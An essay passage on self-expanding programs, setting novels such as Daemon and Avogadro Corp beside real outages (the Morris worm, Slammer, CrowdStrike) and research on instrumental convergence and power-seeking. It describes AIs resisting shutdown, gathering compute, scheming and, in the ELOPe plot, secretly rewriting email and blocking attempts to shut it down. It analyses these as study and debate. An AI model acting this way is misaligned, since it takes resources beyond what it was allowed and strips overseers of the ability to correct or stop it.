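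Vinge had thought harder than Ryan about how much computing power a distributed mind would need; Ryan's P-1 chats at normal speed. Abbate lists the need for massive computing power as one of the things that drive Vinge's plot. But Vinge's estimates now look far too pessimistic. His protagonist, Pollack, doubts that anyone will ever write a program that can pass for human in a long conversation, while today's language models converse fluently in real time using a tiny fraction of the world's computers.

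The book ends with another program growing in the network. Debby has adapted the kernel to hold a human personality and is gradually copying herself into it so that she will survive her body's death. She hides this from the government but tells Pollack, who decides not to stop her, although she says he probably still could. He expects her to be a guardian angel, but his opinion of her character is the only safeguard.

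### Tron and Neuromancer

In the film *Tron* (1982), the Master Control Program began as a chess program at a software company and has become more capable by absorbing other programs. It now wants the Pentagon's computers because it believes it can run things far better than people do. A programmer whom it has pulled into the computer helps a security program called Tron destroy it before it can carry out its plans, so nothing fails in the outside world. In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an international force called the Turing police exists to stop AIs from exceeding their permitted intelligence, and one AI kills three of the force's agents.

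### October 1987: selling by formula

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent, which is still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many people blamed program trading, in which a computer works out trades in many shares at once and the orders go to the exchange as a batch.

The main suspected cause was portfolio insurance. A fund using it follows a formula to sell as prices fall, usually by selling share-index futures (contracts to trade at a set price later). This limits the loss for one fund, but when many funds use similar formulas, their sales can push prices down further and trigger more sales. Other traders spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York by buying the cheap futures and selling the shares.

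The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by former senator Nicholas Brady, delivered its report to President Reagan on 8 January. The task force concluded that portfolio insurance had made the crash worse, both directly and indirectly (Los Angeles Times, 1988). It wanted a single agency to oversee all the financial markets, and "circuit breakers" such as price limits and coordinated trading halts. Traders generally thought this too radical, according to *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

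The stock market fell 6.7 per cent on the day the Brady Commission's report came out. The investor George Soros took this as proof that trend-following makes markets unstable, since he could see no other explanation for the fall. In *Brady Commission Should've Stressed Market Stability* (1988), he blamed portfolio insurance along with several habits that don't require a computer, such as judging fund managers by their recent performance. He thought that easy trading could also do harm because it encourages people to follow the trend.

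Gould (1988), testifying in June, was less worried. He saw no evidence that daily price swings had increased, except between October 1987 and January 1988. Swings had been moderate to low from 1983 to 1986, while futures trading was growing fast. He warned that narrow price limits would shut the markets often and disrupt them further. Culp, an analyst at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, also expected the task force's proposals to backfire. Gould's figures are fair evidence against the claim that computers had made every day's trading wilder, but they are weak evidence about portfolio insurance, which may do very little for years and then make one bad day much worse.

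The 1987 crash supports one idea in *True Names*, that people can together cause a disaster while each pursues a reasonable aim. But nobody was fighting over computers, and no program tried to get more of them. The depression didn't happen either. In March 1988 the White House credited the financial system with "notable success in withstanding the shock" (Reagan Library, 1988), and the United States had no recession until 1990. Prices recovered more slowly than in the 2010 Flash Crash, and the Dow took almost two years to return to its earlier peak.

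### November 1988: the Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the worm that got into thousands of computers on the evening of 2 November 1988. It attacked two kinds of computer running Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system. It spread by exploiting flaws in a mail program and in a program for looking up other users, by guessing passwords, and by using links between machines that were set up to let each other's users in without a password.

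Morris had included a check for machines that already had a copy, so that two copies meeting on one machine would normally become one. But one copy in seven skipped the check, probably so that administrators couldn't keep the worm out by faking a reply that a copy was already there, and one in seven was far too many to keep the copying limited. At PARC, new copies had crashed before they could report in. In both cases, copying ran out of control because the program failed to keep track of its copies.

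At the University of Utah, the worm quickly overloaded one computer. The computer's load (roughly, the number of programs competing for the processor) was normally between 0.5 and 2 at nine in the evening, but that night it reached 7 at 9.41 and 16 at 10.01. Five minutes later the computer hit its limit of 100 running programs and became unusable. An administrator killed the copies of the worm, but others arrived and the load rose to 27. He shut the machine down, but after it restarted, the load reached 37 while he was still killing copies.

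In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) studied three reconstructions of the worm's code and concluded that it was "benign in intent". The worm wrote nothing to disk except the files it needed to install itself, and it sent out no information except copies of itself. Nobody could be sure of this during the attack, and a common fear was that the worm was quietly altering files while people looked for a cure.

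The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is doubtful. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined it in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). Staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had reportedly estimated that the worm infected 10 per cent of their machines, and someone applied that share to the whole internet, which had about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network thought that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. He put the total cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its own loss at $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at $100,000, mostly in staff time.

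The 1988 worm did little financial damage compared with the worldwide depression in True Names. It had no intelligence or goals. The internet then connected researchers, and the worm didn't reach classified or operational military systems or cut anyone off from their telephone or bank. Most sites had removed it by Friday evening, two days after it appeared.

The worm did match the less glamorous parts of the fiction. Benford and Gerrold had both described self-copying programs that slow their hosts down, and the worm slowed computers across the country without any code meant to cause damage. It also resembled the outage in *True Names*, where the combatants cause harm by using up computing power, although the worm had no opponent until administrators started killing it. It had no equivalent of the stop message at PARC, so people had to remove it site by site.

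Computer experts told GAO that a slightly improved version of the worm could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while it changed the information in them. The Mailman in True Names gets into the government's planning programs by the second method. More than a month after the attack, several manufacturers had reportedly still not sent their customers fixes for the two flaws.

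## 2003 to 2021: the technical argument that an optimiser will gather resources

The 1988 worm copied itself because Robert Morris wrote it to do so. In fiction, P-1 looked for storage on Burgess's instructions, and the Mailman gained power because the National Security Agency had designed it to. From 2003 onwards, a few philosophers and computer scientists argued that a capable enough program would gather computers without any such instruction, because computers would help with almost any goal it had. The argument goes roughly like this:

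1. An AI can be very capable and have almost any final goal.
2. It chooses whatever actions it expects to serve that goal best.
3. For most goals, it will do better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources.
4. It will therefore protect itself and gather resources, unless its goal or its situation gives it a reason not to.

Most of the later dispute is about whether the last step follows.

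### Good's explosion and Bostrom's paperclips

The British mathematician I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion decades earlier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result might be a Utopia or human extermination. Good thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

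His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), contains a tighter version of the argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. The first one would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good expected one before the end of the twentieth century, and the paper opens with his claim that human survival depended on building one early.

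Good's machine improves through better designs and needn't take over anyone else's computers.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned against assuming that a superintelligence would have human motives. It might want only to serve humanity, with no wish to revolt. Or its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, perhaps because well-meaning programmers had made a big mistake. In that case it would start turning the earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

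The machine would also resist anyone who tried to correct the mistake. If its goal is to make paperclips, changing that goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it has no reason to accept the change. Bostrom found this partly reassuring, since by the same reasoning a friendly machine would stay friendly. He later used the term "orthogonality thesis" for the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

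### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that, unless its designers are very careful, a robot whose only goal is to play chess will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

He explained the reasoning in a conference presentation, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever being better off by their own standards. An AI that can examine and change its own design will try to remove flaws like this. According to a theorem in economics, an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of its scores for the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

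A robot whose only goal is to win chess games will try to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win while it is off. More computing power improves its search for good moves, and money pays for chess books and tutors. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, concluded that such a harmless-looking goal motivates breaking into computers and robbing banks. The robot doesn't need to dislike anyone to do these things. Because its utility function contains only chess, theft and murder count against a plan only if they reduce the number of games it wins.

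Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that a system acts on them "unless something explicitly contradicts" them. He was therefore predicting what AI systems would do by default. He recommended both building cooperative goals into these systems and creating laws to restrain them.

He overstated how strongly consistent preferences lead a machine to gather resources. A machine whose only goal is to finish one game of chess and then switch itself off has perfectly consistent preferences but little reason to gather resources. The argument works only if the machine's goals are open-ended, or at least hard to be sure of achieving.

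### Infrastructure profusion

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a much wider audience. It lists five instrumental goals that very different agents would share: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources".

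Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion. An agent turns much of the reachable universe into infrastructure for its goal, and humanity loses whatever it might have done with that universe. The paperclip factories are one example. Another is a machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) credit this example to Marvin Minsky, who had written the afterword to *True Names*. It is closer than the paperclips to the stories about self-expanding AI, because computers are the resource the machine needs.

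Bostrom argued that a machine with a bounded goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, would still gather resources because it could never be completely certain it had succeeded. It might have miscounted, so it would go on checking, and more computers would let it check more thoroughly. This argument assumes that checking has no drawback under the machine's own goals.

### When an agent stops growing

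Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, a system should move resources between its parts until the last unit given to each part contributes equally to the system's goal. By similar reasoning, an agent should acquire another unit only if the unit adds more than what the agent gives up to get it.

Suppose an agent has one task, and c units of compute give it a probability of success of 1 − 0.5<sup>c</sup>. One unit gives a 50 per cent chance, two give 75 per cent and ten give 99.9 per cent. Each further unit halves the remaining chance of failure, so an agent trying to maximise its chance of success will take all the compute available if taking more has no downside.

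Now suppose that each unit also carries a 1 per cent chance that someone shuts the agent down before it finishes. Its chance of success becomes:

(1 − 0.5<sup>c</sup>) × 0.99<sup>c</sup>

The agent's chance of success is about 92.1 per cent with five units of compute, 92.7 per cent with six and 92.5 per cent with seven, so it does best to stop at six. With 100 units it would have more than enough compute for the task, but its chance of success would be only 37 per cent, because someone would probably have shut it down.

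More generally, if the risk per unit is r, an agent that already has c units gains from another one only while 2<sup>c</sup> is less than (1 + r)/2r. This gives the following stopping points:

| Risk of shutdown per unit | Units the agent takes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 63.8% |
| 1% | 6 | 92.7% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 98.9% |
| 0.01% | 13 | 99.86% |
| 0.0001% | 19 | 99.998% |
| None | No limit | Approaches 100% |

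Cutting the risk from 1 per cent to one in a million makes acquiring compute ten thousand times safer, but the agent acquires only about three times as much. Similarly, Bostrom's machine with its million paperclips may never eliminate its remaining doubt, but that doubt soon becomes too small to justify even a slight risk.

The result also depends on the goal. A paperclip maker whose output is proportional to its compute has no diminishing returns. If it loses all its output when it is shut down, it does best on average by stopping at either 99 or 100 units, which are equally good, although it then has about a 63 per cent chance of shutdown. This agent is far more dangerous than the one that stops at six.

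Real risks probably wouldn't stay constant. If nobody can shut the agent down once it has 20 units, the agent with a single task still stops at six, because going on would lower its chance of success to about 82 per cent. The paperclip maker carries on past 20 and has no reason to stop. Omohundro's robot also scatters copies of itself so that losing one matters less, and extra machines could then make it safer. An agent therefore grows without limit only if, at least from some point onwards, acquiring more takes almost no resources and carries almost no risk.

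### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner and colleagues turned part of the argument into mathematics in a paper that first appeared in 2019 and reached its published form in 2021. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The model has a finite list of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to any given state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with a discount rate setting how much future reward counts.

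"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, how much reward an agent could collect from there if it acted perfectly, averaged over many possible reward functions. For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever and gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one and gets 2/3 on average. With ten states to choose from, the average is 10/11, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

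Turner and colleagues then prove that optimal policies "tend to" keep options open, in a technical sense. They take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards. One action tends to be optimal over another if it is the better choice in at least as many of the shuffled versions as the other is. Whenever shutdown is the best outcome, swapping its reward with another state's makes that other state best, so shutdown can't be best in more shuffles than the other state. If the agent could settle in any of ten states, all with different rewards, and one of them is shutdown, then shutdown is best in only a tenth of the shuffles.

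Under the most widely applicable theorem, agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time tend to end up in the larger set of long-run outcomes. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Most shuffled reward functions therefore favour survival, including ones that look nothing like the game's real score.

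The proof requires a finite model, an agent that sees the current state completely, and an optimal policy. The environment must also be symmetric, in that the branch with more options contains a copy of everything in the other branch. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can make this condition hard to satisfy. The 1 per cent risk in the compute example probably has this effect, because an agent that takes another machine no longer has exact copies of the options it had before.

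The theorem also includes nothing about computers or money. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they acknowledge that they have no formal account of when power-seeking disempowers others. In one of their examples, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

Later papers relaxed the assumption of perfect play. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced it with retargetability, which means roughly that changing an agent's goal can redirect it to different outcomes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) examines how an agent would act in a new situation under each of the goals that fit its training. The more weight the agent gives to future reward, the larger the proportion of these goals that lead it to avoid shutdown.

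### Are trained systems optimisers of this kind?

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the 2021 theorem, has since criticised it sharply. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he called his two papers on the subject "irrelevant counting arguments" and regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking theorems.

One of Turner's complaints was about the word "reward". In modern reinforcement learning, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network. It doesn't follow that the trained network tries to maximise reward, and Turner knew of no system that intentionally did so.

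Turner mainly criticised a counting argument about scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. According to this argument, training will probably produce a schemer, because many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour. Turner replied with an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in which a network is trained to add four-digit numbers using some of the possible sums. Far more functions fit only the training sums than also get new ones right, so by the same reasoning the network should fail on new sums, but networks in fact learn to add. The number of possible goals that favour scheming, or power, is therefore very weak evidence about which goal training will produce.

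This undermines the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't remove the danger. Turner still worried about people turning AI models into agents and giving them large projects. In reply to a reader, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea to train systems for a very long time on the results they achieve, until they learn to pursue outcomes in general. Developers have since trained many models to act as agents on long tasks, so these cases matter more now than they did in 2024.

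### Having resources and pursuing them

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue resources just because they would help it. He points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. If a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk.

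Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia, with randomly chosen desires. In a one-off choice between any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions, Gallow finds that she leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that allow more choices later and, in many cases, towards keeping her desires. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. The first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will usually wait.

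This is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow doubts that a preference for having more choices later amounts to seeking survival or power, because it can get Sia killed. In his example, she can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and if she survives, she is offered the same choice again. If she makes a plan and sticks to it, she will probably play roulette at first, because most of the available plans begin that way.

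Gallow's conclusions and the theorem's are both limited because nobody intends to build a machine with random desires. People will pay for systems that win contracts or prove theorems, and such goals may favour extra compute more often than random ones do. But designers are also trying to choose goals that don't cause harm.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from instrumental convergence must also show that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He uses himself as an example. Money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the law.

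His best objection to the theorem is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can move around but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that optimal agents tend to go there. Either the danger is easy to fix by offering every AI a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would realise that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what the agent would do. This objection to the theorem is convincing, but it doesn't affect Omohundro's argument, which doesn't count states.

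Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, a model he calls far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused for sensible moral reasons. Omohundro's robot has no such reasons because its only goal is chess, so the reply suggests that language models are not much like the robot. But the reply is weak evidence about what an AI agent would do, since a model can give the right answer in conversation and behave differently during a task.

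Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute another part of the thesis in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, contrary to what Bostrom had argued since 2003.

Two other recent papers defend narrower versions of instrumental convergence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the human ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal. It derives this from premises about the agent's persistence, not from assumptions about which goals are common, and so avoids part of Gallow's criticism. It concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". In the compute example, a seventh unit would make the task easier, but we need to know the size of the incentive to see that the agent should leave that unit alone.

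Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal. The claim may not be very useful for prediction, because it isn't always possible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. But he thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The compute example is similar, since the paperclip maker becomes unstoppable once nobody can switch it off.

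Most of these critics agree with Omohundro that resources are useful for many goals. They doubt that this alone shows how much an AI will take, and the compute example suggests they are right. Omohundro's argument is still a good reason to worry about an agent with an open-ended goal, few scruples and cheap access to computers.

### Motives without monsters, and no promised crash

The theory gives a self-expanding program a simpler motive than most of the fiction does. P-1 must develop its "hunger and fear" into a personality before it starts building itself a safer home. Omohundro's robot would do the same just to play chess, without feeling anything. An AI needs no malice or moment of awakening to become dangerous. Among the earlier characters, the Mailman comes closest to the theory, because it takes control to protect a computer system.

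The theory is much less help with the second half of the plot, because it does not in itself predict a market crash or a blackout. An agent that wants more computers depends on the economy, as P-1 does, at least until it can supply its own electricity and spare parts. If it plans to buy compute, it also needs its money to keep its value. Infrastructure profusion would end the human economy, but the agent could keep every power station running at full capacity for its own use.

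Researchers who use the argument don't usually describe damage to particular services. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts power-seeking as high-impact if it does, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total. That threshold is 100,000 times the Harvard researcher's highest cost estimate for the 1988 worm, but the damage could come from theft, sabotage, war or many other causes.

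An agent of this kind could still cause resource starvation, a fight over the computers or a deliberate blackout. Whether any of this happens depends on how well people can detect the agent and how much spare capacity there is, and the theory doesn't specify either. It also allows for an undramatic outcome, in which the agent takes six units of compute, finishes its task and goes unnoticed.

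## 2006 to 2012: novels in which software takes over servers and daily life stops

While Omohundro and Bostrom were working out why a machine might gather resources, the software developers Daniel Suarez and William Hertling were writing novels about programs that do. Suarez self-published *Daemon* in 2006, and its sequel, *Freedom™*, followed in 2010. His program breaks into companies' computers and keeps control of the machines by threatening the owners. Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011) and *A.I. Apocalypse* (2012) begin a series. The program in the first book persuades its owners to give it more servers, and the one in the second infects everything it can reach.

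### Daemon and Freedom™

Suarez designed database systems for companies. In Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez*, he recalled noticing that an algorithm he was working on "tells a thousand people what to do", and he developed the novel from that observation.

A daemon, in computing, is a program that runs in the background and acts at set times or when certain events occur. Matthew Sobol, a rich game designer dying of brain cancer, leaves one behind to monitor the news. When his obituary appears, the Daemon kills programmers who helped build it without knowing its purpose. Tens of millions of dollars move from Sobol's accounts to offshore ones, along with money he borrowed in his last months. Natalie Philips, a National Security Agency investigator, suspects that thousands of copies of each component exist and that the surviving components can rebuild any that the authorities destroy.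 The Daemon then frames a detective, Pete Sebeck, as the mastermind of a hoax, and the press and most of the government lose interest.

Meanwhile, the Daemon fills corporate networks with worms. Executives receive a video in which Sobol says the Daemon now runs their computers and business will carry on as before, perhaps with fewer faults. If they contact the authorities, it will wipe the company's data. Unlike most ransomware criminals, who make a similar threat to get a payment, Sobol wants permanent control.

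The Daemon finds its followers through a back door in Sobol's games, which picks out skilled players with suitable personalities. The first few thousand are mostly misfits and sociopaths. They build a private network, the darknet, and wear special glasses that overlay its data on the physical world. They rise through 200 levels by completing tasks. The rewards include medical care, a pension and relief from debt. Philips comes to think of the arrangement as a tax that corporate lawyers can't avoid.

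The program has no aims of its own. In an interview with Frank Rieger, reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Daemon*, Suarez called it "a logic tree" with three initial goals: infect corporate networks, gain followers, and manage the followers' work. It sets a task, offers a reward or makes a threat, and scans public news feeds to check whether someone has done the task. It doesn't understand the events it monitors. *A New Hegemonic Hope* (Giguère, 2013) likewise finds that it "has no subjective presence". Later, the followers set tasks themselves and vote on each other's conduct, so its aims come partly from Sobol and partly from them.

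Sobol also programmed the Daemon's apparent survival instinct. He designed it to resist eradication, so it becomes less violent as it spreads and more ruthless as it shrinks. This makes it more like Brunner's worms than P-1. It counts as self-expanding AI mainly because Sobol, the only person who could have called it off, is dead.

The economy does badly in *Freedom™*. In the passages that charlesreid1 collected from the two novels, petrol costs eighteen dollars a gallon and shipping companies idle container ships for lack of cargo. Applications for farm subsidies fall by 90 per cent in some American counties because farmers have joined the darknet and stopped growing subsidised maize. The Daemon also punishes companies for having long supply chains. This is easy because modern firms order goods automatically, so simple bots can pass off their instructions as senior managers' decisions and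 then delete the evidence.

Sobol argues in his defence that global capitalism was going to collapse anyway and that the collapse would have killed billions. The Daemon is supposed to have a replacement ready, made up of towns that grow their own food, generate their own power and make what they need in small workshops.

People plan the worst of the damage. The Daemon has installed a "Destroy" function that can delete the data and backups of every company it infects. A group of financiers and private soldiers triggers the function at almost 80 per cent of the world's most powerful corporations, while using what they believe is a flaw in the code to protect the ones they have invested in. They also plan a three-day blackout to frighten the public into accepting strong leadership. But Sobol left the flaw as bait. The Daemon broadcasts the plot and wipes out the plotters' personal fortunes.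 A recording of Sobol then asks Sebeck whether the Daemon should destroy itself, and Sebeck lets it carry on.

The A.V. Club's *Daniel Suarez*, a review of *Freedom™*, called the central notion "patently impossible" but thought Suarez got the rest of the technology right. Suarez told Rieger that he had written scenes in which the Daemon failed, or left a follower stuck in a hopeless loop, and had cut them because they got in the way of the story. A program that runs on scripts and news reports would constantly make such mistakes. He answered that millions of followers would keep correcting it. That is reasonable for the second book, but in the first, Sobol has to have foreseen nearly everything before he died.

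### Avogadro Corp

ELOPe, the program in *Avogadro Corp*, gets its servers through the company's normal approval process. In Hertling's synopsis, Avogadro is the world's leading internet company, and David Ryan leads the ELOPe project, which rewords customers' emails to make them more persuasive. ELOPe works, but it needs thousands of times more servers than any other project, and David hides this from the executives. The vice-president of operations gives him and his chief architect, Mike Williams, two weeks to cut its server use or lose the servers altogether.

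The takeover then goes like this:

1. A few days before the deadline, David accepts that they can't fix the performance. He stays up late and adds an instruction to maximise the project's success. ELOPe begins to filter the company's email and secretly rewrite any message that mentions ELOPe.
2. The people who read these messages allocate thousands of new servers to the project and send experts in high-performance computing to improve its code.
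3. More harmless-looking emails bring in more resources and new capabilities, which make ELOPe more powerful.
4. ELOPe starts to manipulate staff in order to remove threats. It sends Mike on a wild goose chase to Wisconsin just when David needs him.
5. An elderly auditor, Gene Keyes, finds financial oddities that all point to the project. He, David and Mike try to shut ELOPe down, and it blocks each attempt.

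Gene is useful because he distrusts computers and works only from paper records. Investigators in *True Names* also discovered tampering through an office that still used paper.

ELOPe illustrates instrumental convergence better than any program discussed so far. Nobody tells it to collect servers or defend itself, but the project can't succeed without servers. David's instruction also sets no limit on how much the project should succeed or what methods ELOPe can use. Adding computers carries little risk for ELOPe, at least at first, because their owners have approved every one.

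The ending goes against the usual pattern. As the three men prepare for a final confrontation, Mike sees in the news that ELOPe seems to be bringing about peace agreements and stabilising financial markets, so they have to ask whether to fight it at all. In the sequel, set ten years later, ELOPe runs its own data centres and its existence is kept secret. Avogadro's chief executive has become president of the United States.

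ELOPe's good works fit its instruction, because a project inside a huge internet company probably does better when customers have money and nobody is at war. But they don't make ELOPe safe, because the same instruction would favour a recession or a war if either ever helped the project more.

The book came out of a lunchtime argument in which a friend told Hertling that human programmers weren't clever enough to create an AI as clever as themselves, and challenged him to describe how it could happen. Hertling answered that they might do it by accident while working on something else. The email feature has held up well, since language models now reword people's messages every day, but it is harder to believe that one late night of "subtle modifications" could turn a program that improves sentences into one that plans around an entire company.

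### A.I. Apocalypse

Leon Tsarev, a bright high-school student in New York, has an uncle in Russia who runs a botnet (a network of infected computers under one person's control) for the mafia. The botnet has shrunk, and the mafia threatens to kill the uncle, and then Leon, unless somebody restores it. Leon knows more about biology than about computer viruses. According to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2015), he writes a virus that evolves and can take useful algorithms from the systems it infects, much as bacteria pick up genes from each other. He calls it Phage, and his uncle uploads it to the 5,000 computers he has left.

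When he wakes up, almost every personal computer and networked device is running Phage and nothing else. Nearly all network traffic is copies of Phage trying to spread. Telephones, appliances, electronic door locks, vehicles and utilities have stopped working, and payments presumably have too, since tills and bank computers need the same networks. New York starts to burn because the fire engines can't move. Only military networks, which sit behind strict firewalls, and ELOPe's servers escape. ELOPe noticed the attack early, but its servers have to spend much of their capacity keeping Phage out.

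This is the clearest case of resource starvation in fiction. Phage uses up the processing time that fire engines need, without intending to disable them. P-1 took only what its hosts could spare because it needed to hide, but a copy of Phage gains nothing by hiding once its rivals are using every processor they can get.

The copies then begin to cooperate, as cells do in a body, and Phage eventually becomes conscious. Warwick, who reviewed both of Hertling's novels, describes colonies of viruses that fight each other and later the human race, until Avogadro's AI, which took over servers in the first book, saves humanity.

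### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer, a real worm, had already shown how quickly such an outbreak can happen. It began infecting computers running SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It used a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix about six months earlier.

Slammer was only 376 bytes long, so it fitted into a single packet (the unit in which the internet carries data), which it sent to randomly chosen addresses. If the packet reached a vulnerable machine, that machine started sending packets too. Slammer moved straight on to the next address, whereas earlier worms had to wait for a reply before they could do anything.

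*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates the worm's growth partly from a log of traffic to an unused network at the University of Wisconsin. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take one second. Code Red, the fastest worm before it, took about 37 minutes to double in 2001.

The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in half an hour and estimated the total at 75,000 or more. Growing from one infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings. At 8.5 seconds each, that is about 138 seconds.

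The doubling time can be estimated roughly from the search rate and the number of vulnerable addresses. In the early phase, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so if 75,000 of them were vulnerable, one attempt in 57,000 would succeed, and each copy would find a new victim about every 14 seconds. Because the victims also start searching, the total doubles sooner, in about 10 seconds.

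Growth can't continue at this rate, since the worm increasingly hits machines that it has already infected. If N machines are vulnerable and one is infected at the start, the number infected after t seconds is:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × 2<sup>−t/8.5</sup>)

With N at 75,000, this gives:

| Time since the first infection | Doubling without limit | Doubling with 75,000 vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|
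| 1 minute | 133 | 133 |
| 2 minutes | 17,800 | 14,400 |
| 2 minutes 18 seconds | 75,000 | 37,500 |
| 3 minutes | 2.4 million | 72,700 |
| 4 minutes | 316 million | 75,000 |

With unlimited doubling, it would take just over four and a half minutes for the copies to outnumber the addresses the internet had. If the number of computers to infect is limited, growth looks the same at first, then slows and stops.

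Slammer followed this curve early on and then fell behind it, because it was also running out of bandwidth. If 75,000 copies had each kept trying 4,000 addresses a second, they would have sent 300 million packets a second. The actual peak, after about three minutes, was just over 55 million, because the copies were competing for the same connections and some networks had shut down under the load. Even so, the worm infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

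*Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same team, describes the damage. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, as did data-entry terminals for the emergency telephone service in Bellevue, Washington. Airlines cancelled flights. The worm contained no code to do any of this. In most cases, a few infected machines inside an organisation sent packets as fast as they could, which filled its internet connection or crashed its network equipment and cut off the healthy computers.

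Many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's packets within an hour, which relieved the networks but came long after almost every vulnerable machine had been infected. Luckily, they could block the packets safely because Slammer used a network port that hardly anything important depended on. Moore and colleagues thought that if the worm had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm. Nicholas Weaver, a member of the team, pointed out in an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) that a slightly larger version could have erased the infected machines' hard drives.

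### CrowdStrike, July 2024

A faulty security update, not a worm, caused the largest failure of this general kind. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and starts early so that it can catch malicious programs before they load. The company regularly sends the software small files describing new methods of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed the computers that received it.

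CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. One type of file had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but the software supplied only 20 values. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never looked for the missing value. The new file required a specific match, so the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check passed the file because the check was also designed for 21 values. The company didn't release the file in stages, which would have limited the damage.

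The file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. In those 78 minutes, it crashed more than a hundred times as many machines as Slammer is known to have infected. In the same Microsoft piece, Muffett contrasts the 1 per cent with the 10 per cent of the internet often attributed to the Morris worm, although the Morris figure is doubtful.

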